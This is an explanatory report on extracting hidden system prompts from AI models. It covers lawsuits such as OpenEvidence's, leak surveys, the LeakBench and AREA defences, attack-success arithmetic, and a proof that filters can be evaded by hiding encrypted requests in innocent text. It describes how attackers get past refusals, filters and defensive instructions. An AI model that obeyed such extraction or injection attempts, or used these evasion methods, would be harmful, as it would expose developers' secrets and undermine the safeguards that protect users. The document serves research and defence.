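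Bush and Gray think that existing cases favour developers. They rely most on *duPont v. Christopher*, a 1970 decision by a federal appeals court. Photographers had flown through public airspace to take pictures of a chemical plant that duPont was building. They didn't trespass, but the court decided that conduct can be improper, even if it isn't otherwise illegal, when it falls below accepted standards of commercial morality. The court was particularly concerned about devious methods that the owner couldn't reasonably defend against. On this reasoning, a person who deceives a model into disclosing what its developer told it to withhold may have acted improperly, even though anyone can open the chat window.

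In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to collect far more of a publicly searchable database than a person could have collected by hand. Another appeals court decided that this could be improper even though each query was ordinary. It also decided that a way of getting information isn't proper just because the information was weakly protected.

*Compulife* helps a developer less than Bush and Gray suggest, because the scale of the copying mattered in that case and a user might obtain a whole system prompt with one message. Their third example, *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), involved a competitor that obtained software by deception and then used it to extract trade secrets. That resembles registering under someone else's identifier, but not asking a public chatbot an odd question.

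People who disagree begin with the fact that the interface is public. Grimmelmann told Bloomberg Law that extracting prompts is "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering" and something of a competitive sport. Fabio Marino, an intellectual property lawyer, said that a user with legitimate access who merely asked the right questions could argue that they had not misappropriated anything. Agatha Liu, another intellectual property lawyer, called the practice "not a good thing, but it's not terribly illegal".

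Bush and Gray reply that reverse engineering means working backwards from a finished product through independent effort, whereas prompt injection deceives the product into revealing the information. This reply is open to question because it assumes that a person can deceive a model in the legal sense. Giving a company false credentials is plainly a misrepresentation to the company, but it remains unsettled whether typing a misleading sentence to its software is one too.

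Changes in technology could weaken the *duPont* argument in two ways. Goldman told Bloomberg Law that aerial photography was expensive in 1970, while today anyone can look at a site on Google Earth. A method of looking may seem less improper as it becomes common. Cheaper defences could also weaken the argument, because it is harder to claim that no reasonable defence existed if a filter would have stopped the attack and the developer didn't install one.

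### Breaking the terms of use

A contract claim avoids most of these questions because the developer doesn't need to prove that the prompt was secret or valuable. In Massachusetts, the developer has to show that it and the user had an agreement in which each gave something, that it was ready to keep its side, and that the user broke the agreement and caused harm.

Contract claims can also cover more kinds of manipulation than trade secret claims can. Terms of use can forbid jailbreaks, false claims to a discount, and making a burger chain's assistant write code, which trade secret law does not address. Whether the terms protect a developer from liability to people injured by a jailbroken product is a separate question.

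The developer first has to show that the user agreed to its terms. Under OpenEvidence's terms, anyone who used the service accepted them. Pathway Medical argued that unregistered visitors never had to click anything to accept these terms and that Massachusetts courts don't enforce such arrangements. This argument is weaker when the user has created an account, as Pathway's chief medical officer did, but whether the terms bind that user can still depend on what the sign-up page looked like. Steptoe recommends requiring users to accept the terms on a screen before they start, explicitly banning prompt injection, and stating the remedies for attempts to get round safeguards.

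Harm is often difficult to prove. Pathway argued that a conversation that "went nowhere" had caused OpenEvidence no loss that a court could compensate. Someone who uses a shop's assistant for homework may cause the shop a real loss, but probably less than a lawyer would charge for one letter. Closing the account or limiting its use is the only sensible way to enforce the terms against most repurposing.

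### Unauthorised access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Many courts interpret it narrowly because a broad reading in a dispute between companies would also apply in prosecutions and make more people criminals.

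In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. The officer was entitled to use the database for police work, and the court decided that using it for a bad reason didn't exceed that access. Lawyers summarise the test as whether the gates are up or down, meaning that if a person may enter a part of a computer, their purpose doesn't matter.

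An appeals court applied similar reasoning in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), which concerned a company that collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. The court observed that the public parts of a website have no access limits to break. Pathway relied heavily on this decision, although it doesn't bind judges in Massachusetts. Neither do *duPont* and *Compulife*, so the judge could have found either side's main precedents persuasive but didn't have to follow them.

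This test fits a system prompt badly. A developer can say that the gate to the chat window is up and the gate to the prompt is down, but the prompt and the user's message are in one stream of text. The second gate may therefore be only the model's tendency to refuse, and getting past that is hard to describe as a break-in.

A developer has a better case against users who give false credentials, because a registration check actually restricts access. Pathway answered that its chief medical officer could have typed the same messages into the public version without an account. But according to the complaint, the public version allowed two questions a week, so even two dozen messages would have taken almost three months.

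The developer also needs to show a loss that the statute covers. OpenEvidence said that it had spent well over $5,000, the minimum for its claim, on investigating and blocking accounts linked to Pathway. Pathway replied that the statute covers technical harm, such as crashes or deleted files, and that blocking a competitor's accounts isn't a response to such harm.

### Circumventing a technical protection

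The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress wrote with encryption and passwords in mind, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. To use the Act against a user, a developer therefore has to show that the prompt or other code is a copyrighted work, that a measure effectively controlled access to it, and that the user circumvented the measure.

Barry Sookman (2025), a lawyer who writes about technology, describes a December 2025 ruling that makes this harder. A publisher had sued OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. The court decided that robots.txt wasn't an access control under the statute, because an access control has to require something, such as a key or a process, before it gives access. Like robots.txt, a defensive instruction doesn't lock anything.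 A guardrail that blocks replies is closer to a lock, so a claim based on one might do better.

According to Pathway Medical, a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office concluded that adversarial prompts don't count as circumvention, because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The report dealt with research and doesn't bind courts, but defendants can cite it as a respectable authority.

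### The UK and the European Union

European law offers similar claims, with some differences. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows people to observe, study and test a product that is available to the public, unless they have a valid legal duty not to acquire the secret. Whether extraction was lawful could therefore depend partly on whether the terms of use contain an enforceable ban on it. The directive also prohibits conduct contrary to honest commercial practices, a test similar to the one in *duPont*. The UK adopted rules based on the directive in 2018 and kept them after leaving the EU.

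The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the person breaches no security measure. EU law requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access only when it breaches a security measure, so their courts may face the same uncertainty as American courts about what counts as one.

EU law also limits how much a company can keep secret. Steptoe notes that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. It adds that people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, even when a company claims trade secrecy. Showing documents to a regulator doesn't make them public, but Steptoe advises developers not to rely on secrecy alone.

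### How the OpenEvidence cases ended

OpenEvidence brought two more lawsuits in June 2025, the first against Doximity, which runs an online platform for doctors. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors to make the assistant reveal proprietary code. The claims again included trade secrets, computer access and circumvention.

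In September, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the information couldn't be secret because, by OpenEvidence's own account, anyone could easily have obtained it by asking the assistant. Steptoe compares this to the argument that a gadget's design isn't a trade secret if anyone can buy the gadget and take it apart.

This reply shows how few situations support a developer's trade secret claim. The rival acquired nothing if the assistant refused, as Pathway said it had, and there was no secret if the assistant told anyone who asked. The claim is strongest when the developer can prove that its defences were good enough to stop ordinary users but a skilled attacker got through.

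OpenEvidence didn't contest the point and filed an amended complaint without its trade secret and copyright claims. Bush and Gray cite these filings under the Pathway case's number (10471), but Steptoe's notes show that they belong to the Doximity case (11802). The defendants later admitted that they had caused queries about a system prompt to reach OpenEvidence's platform. The contract claim survived another attempt to have it dismissed. At that stage, a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would support the claim if true, so OpenEvidence hadn't yet proved a breach or any loss.

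OpenEvidence withdrew its separate lawsuit against Pathway in October because Doximity had announced in August that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations more efficiently in the Doximity case. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", so OpenEvidence remained free to sue again.

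OpenEvidence filed the other June lawsuit in California against Veracity-Health, the company behind Vera Health. It alleged that Veracity-Health had asked OpenEvidence's assistant more than 600 carefully chosen questions and used the answers to build a model that behaved like it. Steptoe points out that OpenEvidence made no trade secret claim in this case, perhaps because the assistant shows its answers to every user. It relied on breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the two companies told the court at the end of October 2025 that they had settled.

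Only the Doximity case was left, and it became more hostile. In November 2025 Doximity and Pathway accused OpenEvidence of using the courts in a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The court later paused the case for mediation. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reports that all three companies told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had a settlement in principle. Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Doximity and OpenEvidence had settled. Three lawsuits over 20 months have produced no ruling on whether extracting a prompt by conversation is improper.

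### Organised abuse

Legal action has a clearer purpose against groups that make a business of misuse. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members collected login credentials that its customers had accidentally exposed, used them to get into the customers' AI accounts, and altered the services to get round their safety controls. They then sold access, along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

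This case raises few of the difficulties in the OpenEvidence lawsuits, because using another customer's stolen credentials is unauthorised access on almost any reading of the law. Microsoft didn't have to show that a conversation with a model was a form of theft. The court let it seize a website that the network relied on. Microsoft said that members then began to blame one another, and that some contacted its lawyers to implicate others. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

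Few developers have investigators like Microsoft's, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in Iran. Even so, seizing the website disrupted the business without anyone having to appear in court first.

A Brazilian case shows that punishment can be simple when the court already has authority over the person responsible. Bush and Gray describe two lawyers who hid instructions in a court petition to influence the AI tool that helped the judge. Although the tool detected and blocked the text, the court fined the lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) in May 2026 because inserting the instructions had itself breached their duty of good faith. This was indirect injection, and the lawyers had professional duties that a shop's customers don't have.

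### Where legal action falls short

OpenEvidence could identify Pathway's chief medical officer because the account was in the officer's real name. It suspected that Pathway had other accounts under false names but couldn't be sure. Someone who uses a shop's chat window without logging in may leave only an IP address, and the shop would need a court's help to learn whose it was.

Distance also makes it harder to sue users. OpenEvidence had to explain in its complaint why a Massachusetts court should have power over a company and a person in Canada. Massachusetts law requires unfair competition to have taken place mainly in that state, and Pathway answered that claim partly by arguing that any wrongdoing hadn't.

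Lawsuits are also slow compared with the products they concern. Almost two years passed between the 15-minute chat and the settlement. A court can order a known competitor to stop using a prompt, but it can't make people forget the text or remove every copy from the internet. Microsoft could hardly have obtained an order before Kevin Liu published Bing Chat's instructions. If a leaked prompt contains a password, the developer needs to change it the same day.

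The threat of a lawsuit can deter people who have done nothing wrong. OpenEvidence asked the court to make Pathway Medical hand over all versions of its source code and its internal messages for inspection, and surrender any product derived from OpenEvidence's secrets for destruction. Pathway called this an attempt to eliminate a competitor with less money. Whether or not that was fair, a small company facing such demands might settle even if it expected to win.

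Researchers face a similar risk. Terms of use that ban all attempts at extraction would make work like that of Yang and colleagues a breach of contract, even though they warned developers about the leaks. American law gives researchers some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics planned to give employment websites false information to test them for racial and gender discrimination. The court decided that merely breaking a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a company can still sue for breach of contract, and many researchers can't afford to defend themselves.

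Developers can reduce this problem by promising not to sue people who test a product in good faith, without harming other users, and report their findings privately. Developers could still sue a competitor that keeps and uses the prompt.

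## Whether a hidden prompt can be kept hidden without spoiling the product

The secrecy view and the public-prompt view disagree about whether developers can stop users from extracting a prompt without making the assistant noticeably worse. Experiments can answer this question, at least in principle. If developers can do this, secrecy is worth the effort. Otherwise, they do better to follow OWASP and assume that users will read the prompt. Yang and colleagues have gathered the most evidence on this question. They tried to extract prompts from products already in use, tested existing defences in the laboratory, and then built a defence of their own.

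### Leaks from 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues chose 200 applications of varying popularity and purpose from each of six platforms where people build and share such products: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application a set of extraction requests that security enthusiasts had already published. They sent every request ten times because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

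A model may invent a reply that looks like its system prompt. When Yang and colleagues could reach the developer, they asked whether the text was genuine. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies contained text with the same content and two researchers independently confirmed it. A model that invented the same text every time could still pass this test. But in experiments with known prompts, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Ask* that consistency between replies correlated strongly with their similarity to the real text (0.94).

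By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst, though Yang and colleagues don't say which platform is which. These figures measure how many products an outsider with ready-made requests could get to leak, not how often a single attempt succeeds.

Earlier surveys of custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, found much the same. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted the instructions of 98.8% of 10,000 custom GPTs. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 0.47% of its sample resisted all seven attacks it covered.

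Most of these leaks exposed little more than instructions. But 1.6% of the prompts, from roughly 17 applications, contained access secrets, so their developers had an urgent problem. For the other applications, the damage depends on what a competitor or attacker could do with the text.

### What the 52% figure can and can't show

About 52% of the leaking applications had a defensive instruction, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. To judge whether they help, we would also need to know how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one, which is unknown because their prompts stayed hidden.

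If 52% of the 136 applications that did not leak also had a defensive instruction, applications with and without one leaked equally often, so the instruction would have made no difference. If none of the 136 had one, applications with the instruction leaked more often than the rest. Even in the most favourable case, where all 136 had one, about 80% of applications with the instruction leaked, compared with all of those without it.

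Wei and colleagues came closer to making the missing comparison. Their simplest requests worked on 77.5% of the GPTs with defences, but they eventually recovered almost every prompt, so they could read the defences that had resisted those requests. A short statement that the instructions were confidential gave little protection. Longer defences worked better, especially if they included examples of attacks and told the model exactly how to refuse.

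*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reports a far better result for defensive wording, which cut the success rate of prompt extraction from 96.3% to 0% on the researchers' rebuilt copies of GPTs. Attackers could still extract details of custom components in 14.8% of cases on average. Because the researchers designed both the wording and the attacks, their result shows only that good wording can stop a known set of requests, and a developer with a product on a public website also needs to stop requests that aren't known in advance.

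### LeakBench

A defence that stops leaks may also stop the assistant from doing its job. Yang and colleagues built a test called LeakBench to measure both effects. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction requests for each of three models, and about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt.

GPT-4.1 acted as the judge. For extraction requests, it compared each reply with the real prompt and scored the leakage from 1 (least similar) to 10 (most similar). For ordinary questions, it gave one score out of 10 for how useful the reply was and how well it followed the system prompt, and another for how closely it matched the undefended product's reply in accuracy, completeness, tone, sentiment and meaning. Yang and colleagues also used software to measure how close leaked text was in meaning to the prompt, which helps to catch paraphrases.

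They tested seven defences. Four add wording to the prompt, such as a decoy or a limit on quotation. The others were PromptKeeper, which checks replies, and PromptObfuscation and SysVec, which replace the written prompt with numbers. These are the average scores on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) | Match with undefended product (higher is better) |
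|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added wording | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 | 6.59–7.03 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |

Added wording kept the product useful but let much of the prompt leak. SysVec and PromptObfuscation leaked almost nothing but made the product considerably less useful. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to the way both methods learn to imitate the written prompt's effect on a limited set of sample questions, when a real prompt may contain rules that none of those questions trigger. The problem may have been worse for PromptObfuscation because it learned from TruthfulQA, a general set of questions, rather than from questions suited to each product.

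PromptKeeper did badly on both leakage and usefulness with this model. With the other two, it reduced leakage to about 2.5, but usefulness fell to between 4 and 4.5. The method relies on the probabilities of ordinary replies falling within a fairly narrow range. Real products get open-ended questions, so the range is wide and PromptKeeper wrongly flags many good replies as leaks. It then replaces them with answers written under a dummy prompt, which don't follow the developer's instructions.

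Yang and colleagues also tried DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, and it caught only 38.3% of the extraction requests. DataSentinel is trained to detect instructions that tell the model to abandon its task, and many extraction requests don't contain any.

SysVec's average of 1.11 could mean that every attempt recovered a trace of the prompt, or that one attempt in 80 recovered all of it and the rest recovered nothing. The second case would be a serious leak, because a competitor needs to recover the prompt only once.

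The models are a larger problem, because Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are small, date from 2023 and 2024, and are far weaker than the models behind most commercial products in 2026. A stronger model may follow a defensive instruction more reliably and may also recover the intended behaviour better from a compressed prompt. LeakBench therefore gives good evidence that these defences involve a trade-off, but the scores would probably be different for current products.

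### Attention drift

To find out why defensive instructions fail, Yang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A model contains many attention units, and each works in four steps:

1. The unit turns every earlier token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It turns the model's current position into a third list, the query.
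2. It scores each earlier token by how well the token's key matches the query.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The unit multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total on.

In symbols,

attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

where q is the query, K and V hold the keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Softmax exaggerates differences, because each weight is proportional to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the score. A token that leads another by one point gets 2.7 times the weight, and a lead of three points gives it 20 times. The weights have a fixed total, so any attention that goes to the user's message leaves less for the defensive instruction.

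Yang and colleagues combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 extraction requests into 200,000 cases for each model. For each case they calculated

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention from the reply's tokens to the tokens of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the average attention from the reply's tokens to the tokens of the attacker's message. A DAR of 0.5 means the two averages are equal. Successful attacks tended to have a lower DAR than failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this shift "attention drift".

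They then traced where the gap in attention began. The model's internal representations of the hidden prompt and the user's message hardly differed in strength, and their keys differed only slightly. The first clear gap was in the attention scores, and softmax then widened it. The query reflects what the model is about to write, a reply to the user, so it tends to match the user's words better than a standing rule earlier in the text.

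The measured differences were small. On Llama-3.1-8B, 3.58% of the tokens in attackers' messages had a score of zero or above, against 3.31% of those in defensive instructions. The average of these scores was 0.727 for the attackers' messages and 0.631 for the instructions. Tokens with negative scores get little weight, so Yang and colleagues leave them out of their estimate. For two passages of equal length, it is

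attention to attack / attention to defence ≈ e^(μ_A − μ_D) × ρ_A / ρ_D

where μ is the average non-negative score in each passage and ρ is the share of its tokens that have one. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B give about 1.19, so the attacker's message would get only 19% more attention. That seems too little to explain why a model disregards a plain order. A few very high scores could account for the rest, since softmax magnifies them and an average conceals them.

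Low attention to the defensive instruction may also accompany leaks without causing them. A model that is about to reveal the hidden prompt might give the instruction less attention for some other reason. The best way to find out is to change the attention and see whether the leaks stop.

### Attention Re-Anchoring

Yang and colleagues' own defence, Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA), tries to do this. It keeps the written system prompt and defensive instruction, and places a short soft prompt between them and the user's message. The soft prompt consists of eight trained embeddings, and training changes nothing else in the model. The aim is to minimise

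λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

Each L measures a different failure:

- L_t is high when the first token of the reply gives the defensive instruction little attention compared with the user's message. Yang and colleagues calculate it on ordinary questions, so that the shift in attention doesn't depend on a particular kind of attack.
- L_b is high when the model is unlikely to answer an extraction request with the refusal that the defensive instruction prescribes.
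- L_u is high when replies to ordinary questions differ from those the model would give without the defence.

The λs set how much each failure counts. Training used 200 ordinary questions and 20 extraction requests, and took about 9 minutes per system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 30 for SysVec and 39 for PromptObfuscation. AREA is probably faster because it doesn't have to relearn what the prompt already states in words.

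The fairest comparison is with the same kind of defensive instruction on its own:

| Model | Leakage, instruction alone | Leakage, AREA | Usefulness, instruction alone | Usefulness, AREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.73 | 1.57 | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | 1.40 | 7.64 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.76 | 2.06 | 6.64 | 6.27 |

AREA removed most of the leakage and lowered usefulness by 0.4 to 0.8 points. SysVec leaked slightly less on all three models, so a developer concerned only with secrecy would still choose it. Yang and colleagues rank AREA first because their combined score weights secrecy and usefulness equally, and they acknowledge that a different weighting could change its lead. AREA also had the best combined score on larger open models, including two with more than 70 billion parameters.

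Protection got worse when Yang and colleagues left out L_t, which suggests that attention does play a part. It got even worse when they left out L_b, so teaching the model a fixed refusal seems to matter at least as much as redirecting its attention. When they left out L_u, the replies became incoherent.

AREA was also tested in three working assistants built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One played a character, one followed a long set of rules, and one looked up answers in documents. PromptObfuscation preserved the character but damaged the other two assistants, while all three worked about as well with AREA as with no defence. This is encouraging for developers with complicated prompts, who have most to lose if a defence makes the assistant miss a rule.

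AREA must be trained separately for each system prompt, and only someone with access to the model's weights can do it. Yang and colleagues designed it for companies that host applications, so a developer who rents a model would have to wait for the provider to offer it.

The protection can also weaken under repeated attack. An automated attacker that revised its requests based on the replies made slow progress. In a harsher test, Yang and colleagues used the real prompt, which no attacker would have, to select the most successful requests. After 90 rounds, the replies' similarity in meaning to the prompt had reached about 0.67 (1 means identical), mostly through paraphrase. Giving L_u less weight restored much of the protection, so a developer can regain some secrecy by accepting a less useful product.

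### How vendors and developers responded

Yang and colleagues reported the leaks to all six platforms before publishing. All six acknowledged the report, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks' severity, and none had announced a fix by publication.

Part of the reason may be that there is no single fault to repair. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's public bug bounty policy, which excludes model safety issues because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Alibaba and Baidu evidently see a leaked prompt as a security failure, but classifying it that way doesn't give them a way to prevent the next leak.

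Some of the developers acted faster. The maker of the travel planner cancelled the exposed key, and others removed personal information from their prompts. In effect they followed OWASP's advice, because they made the leak less harmful without making the prompt harder to extract.

### Evidence from newer models

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, found that 296 of 363 models disclosed a secret planted in the system prompt. The 50 that didn't included recent flagships such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An older open model, Hermes 3 405B, didn't disclose it either, so passing this test isn't a sure sign of better training. Serpa and colleagues warn that a pass proves only that their own attempts failed. The secret was also a random string of 16 characters, which is easier to recognise and withhold than pages of instructions that shape every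 reply.

Zheng and colleagues' *Just Ask* tested defensive wording on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity between the recovered text and the original by 6% on average, and slightly increased it for Claude. A one-line warning therefore did little even on these stronger models. A detailed description of known attacks reduced the similarity by 18.4%, but the paper didn't measure whether this longer warning made ordinary replies worse.

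Checking replies with ordinary software looks much better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defences in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). A filter that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt had no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The result is weaker than it seems because the researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained the secrets, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt, which is largely what the filter blocks. A paraphrase or translation could get past the filter without being counted as a leak. The researchers also didn't report how often the filter blocked useful replies, and most of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. The result is good evidence that a filter can protect a password,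 which OWASP would keep out of the prompt anyway, but little evidence that it can protect the instructions.

AdvGuard's evaluation comes closer to what is needed, because Nayan and colleagues reported both leakage and false alarms and included attackers that adapted to refusals. But they tested AdvGuard on GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how good the remaining replies are.

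To settle the matter, researchers would have to run a single test on current models, using long prompts from real products and attackers who revise their approach after each refusal. For every defence, the researchers would report how many attackers recovered the prompt at least once, in any wording, and how well the product still did its job compared with an undefended copy. Yang and colleagues suggest also measuring whether someone could build a working clone from what leaked, which would matter most to a worried developer.

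## Whether defences keep working as users adapt

Even a test like that would show only whether a defence works on the day it is tested. A developer also needs to know whether it will still work next year, after users have spent months probing the product and sharing what worked. Pessimists point out that users can try as often as they like, and cite proofs that filters have limits. Optimists cite safeguards that once took experts minutes to defeat and now take hours.

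### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose each attempt to manipulate a product succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. Then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
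| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence becomes ten times better, attackers need about ten times as many attempts. A popular product could easily receive 10,000 attempts, and one success is enough to leak a prompt.

The best current models are near the bottom row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attempts at direct injection, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tried to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so a person with a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

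Real attempts to manipulate a product aren't independent of one another. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every message has a 1% chance of working, or that one message in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a failed message is useless, but anyone who learns the message that works will succeed every time.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, estimated that its indirect injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. But if Astra had a weakness in 8.5% of the scenarios and none in the others, 100 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5% of them. A developer can't tell from the average which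 is closer to the truth.

Attackers also learn from their failures, as the paid attackers in the IH-Challenge tests did, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. OpenAI therefore counts a defence as successful in its tests with adaptive attackers only if every one of n attempts fails. This is more useful to a developer than an average because it measures what a persistent user would achieve.

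### Rate limits and bans

A limit on messages slows an attacker down. If 0.1% of attempts succeed and the attacker can make 10 a day, a success takes 100 days on average, which gives the developer time to notice the attempts and fix the weakness. Unless the developer fixes it, the limit only delays the success. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP also recommends such quotas, but mainly to control computing costs.

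Bans change the calculation more. Suppose the developer detects each failed attempt with probability d and closes the account at once. The chance that an account succeeds before it is closed is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 1% and d at 20%, an account has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before it is banned, so an attacker would need about 21 accounts on average. With p at 0.1%, the attacker would need about 200. Without bans, one account would eventually succeed in either case.

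Whether 21 accounts are a serious obstacle depends on how hard each one is to get. Anyone can open 21 accounts with free email addresses, but few people can get 21 verified professional identities. A shop that lets people chat without logging in can't stop manipulative users by closing their accounts.

The formula assumes that every new account starts afresh. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tries to prevent this by looking for patterns of misuse across accounts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that seem more dangerous, so suspicious behaviour can reduce a user's later chances of success. These measures can also slow or stop legitimate security work, and OpenAI warned customers to expect some disruption.

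Friction also works better when an attacker needs many successes. OpenAI argues in its system card that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so one bad reply matters less than a series. OpenAI therefore relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" in its general products. Friction helps less against a user who wants a discount code or a copy of the prompt, because that user needs to succeed only once.

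### A proof about filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient filter on the user's messages can block every harmful message without also blocking harmless ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solution is

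r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, square the result, and so on, t times in a row. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the previous one. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution to make the key.
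2. Software hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking message. Programs that generate text make random choices between words, and the hidden data takes the place of those random choices. The result looks statistically like any other innocent message.
3. The model recovers the hidden data from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
4. The filter has less computing time than the puzzle requires, so it can't tell this message from a harmless one. If it blocks such messages, it must block harmless ones about equally often.

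Ball and colleagues' proof depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must be slow to solve, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. The filter must run much faster than the model and be unable to inspect the model's internal workings while the product is in use. Innocent messages must vary enough to leave room for the hidden data. The most demanding assumption is that the model searches for the hidden data and acts on it. The researchers build such a model for the proof and acknowledge that it is contrived.

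They reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a fair reason to take the proof seriously, but it doesn't make a shop's AI assistant likely to decode secret puzzles.

The theorem therefore rules out a fast external filter that is guaranteed to protect every model. It doesn't show how often a good filter fails against the users of an ordinary product, which only testing can measure. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but their proof is about specially built models and doesn't support that broader claim.

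They also prove a similar result for filters that check replies, but only where it is hard to judge whether a reply is harmful. They note that the filter is easy to build if the harm is easy to recognise. An order system can compare a discount with the largest one the shop allows, so the proof gives the British shop no reason to distrust its order system. The proof about messages also does not cover checks that read the model's internal state, which Anthropic has since begun to use.

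### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the results of attacks on several generations of the same defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first, which was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most of the harmful requests in a field. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The "constitution" lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and replies of both kinds, and software translates them, rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques. The researchers train two classifiers on these samples. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, the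 researchers can revise the list and generate new samples.

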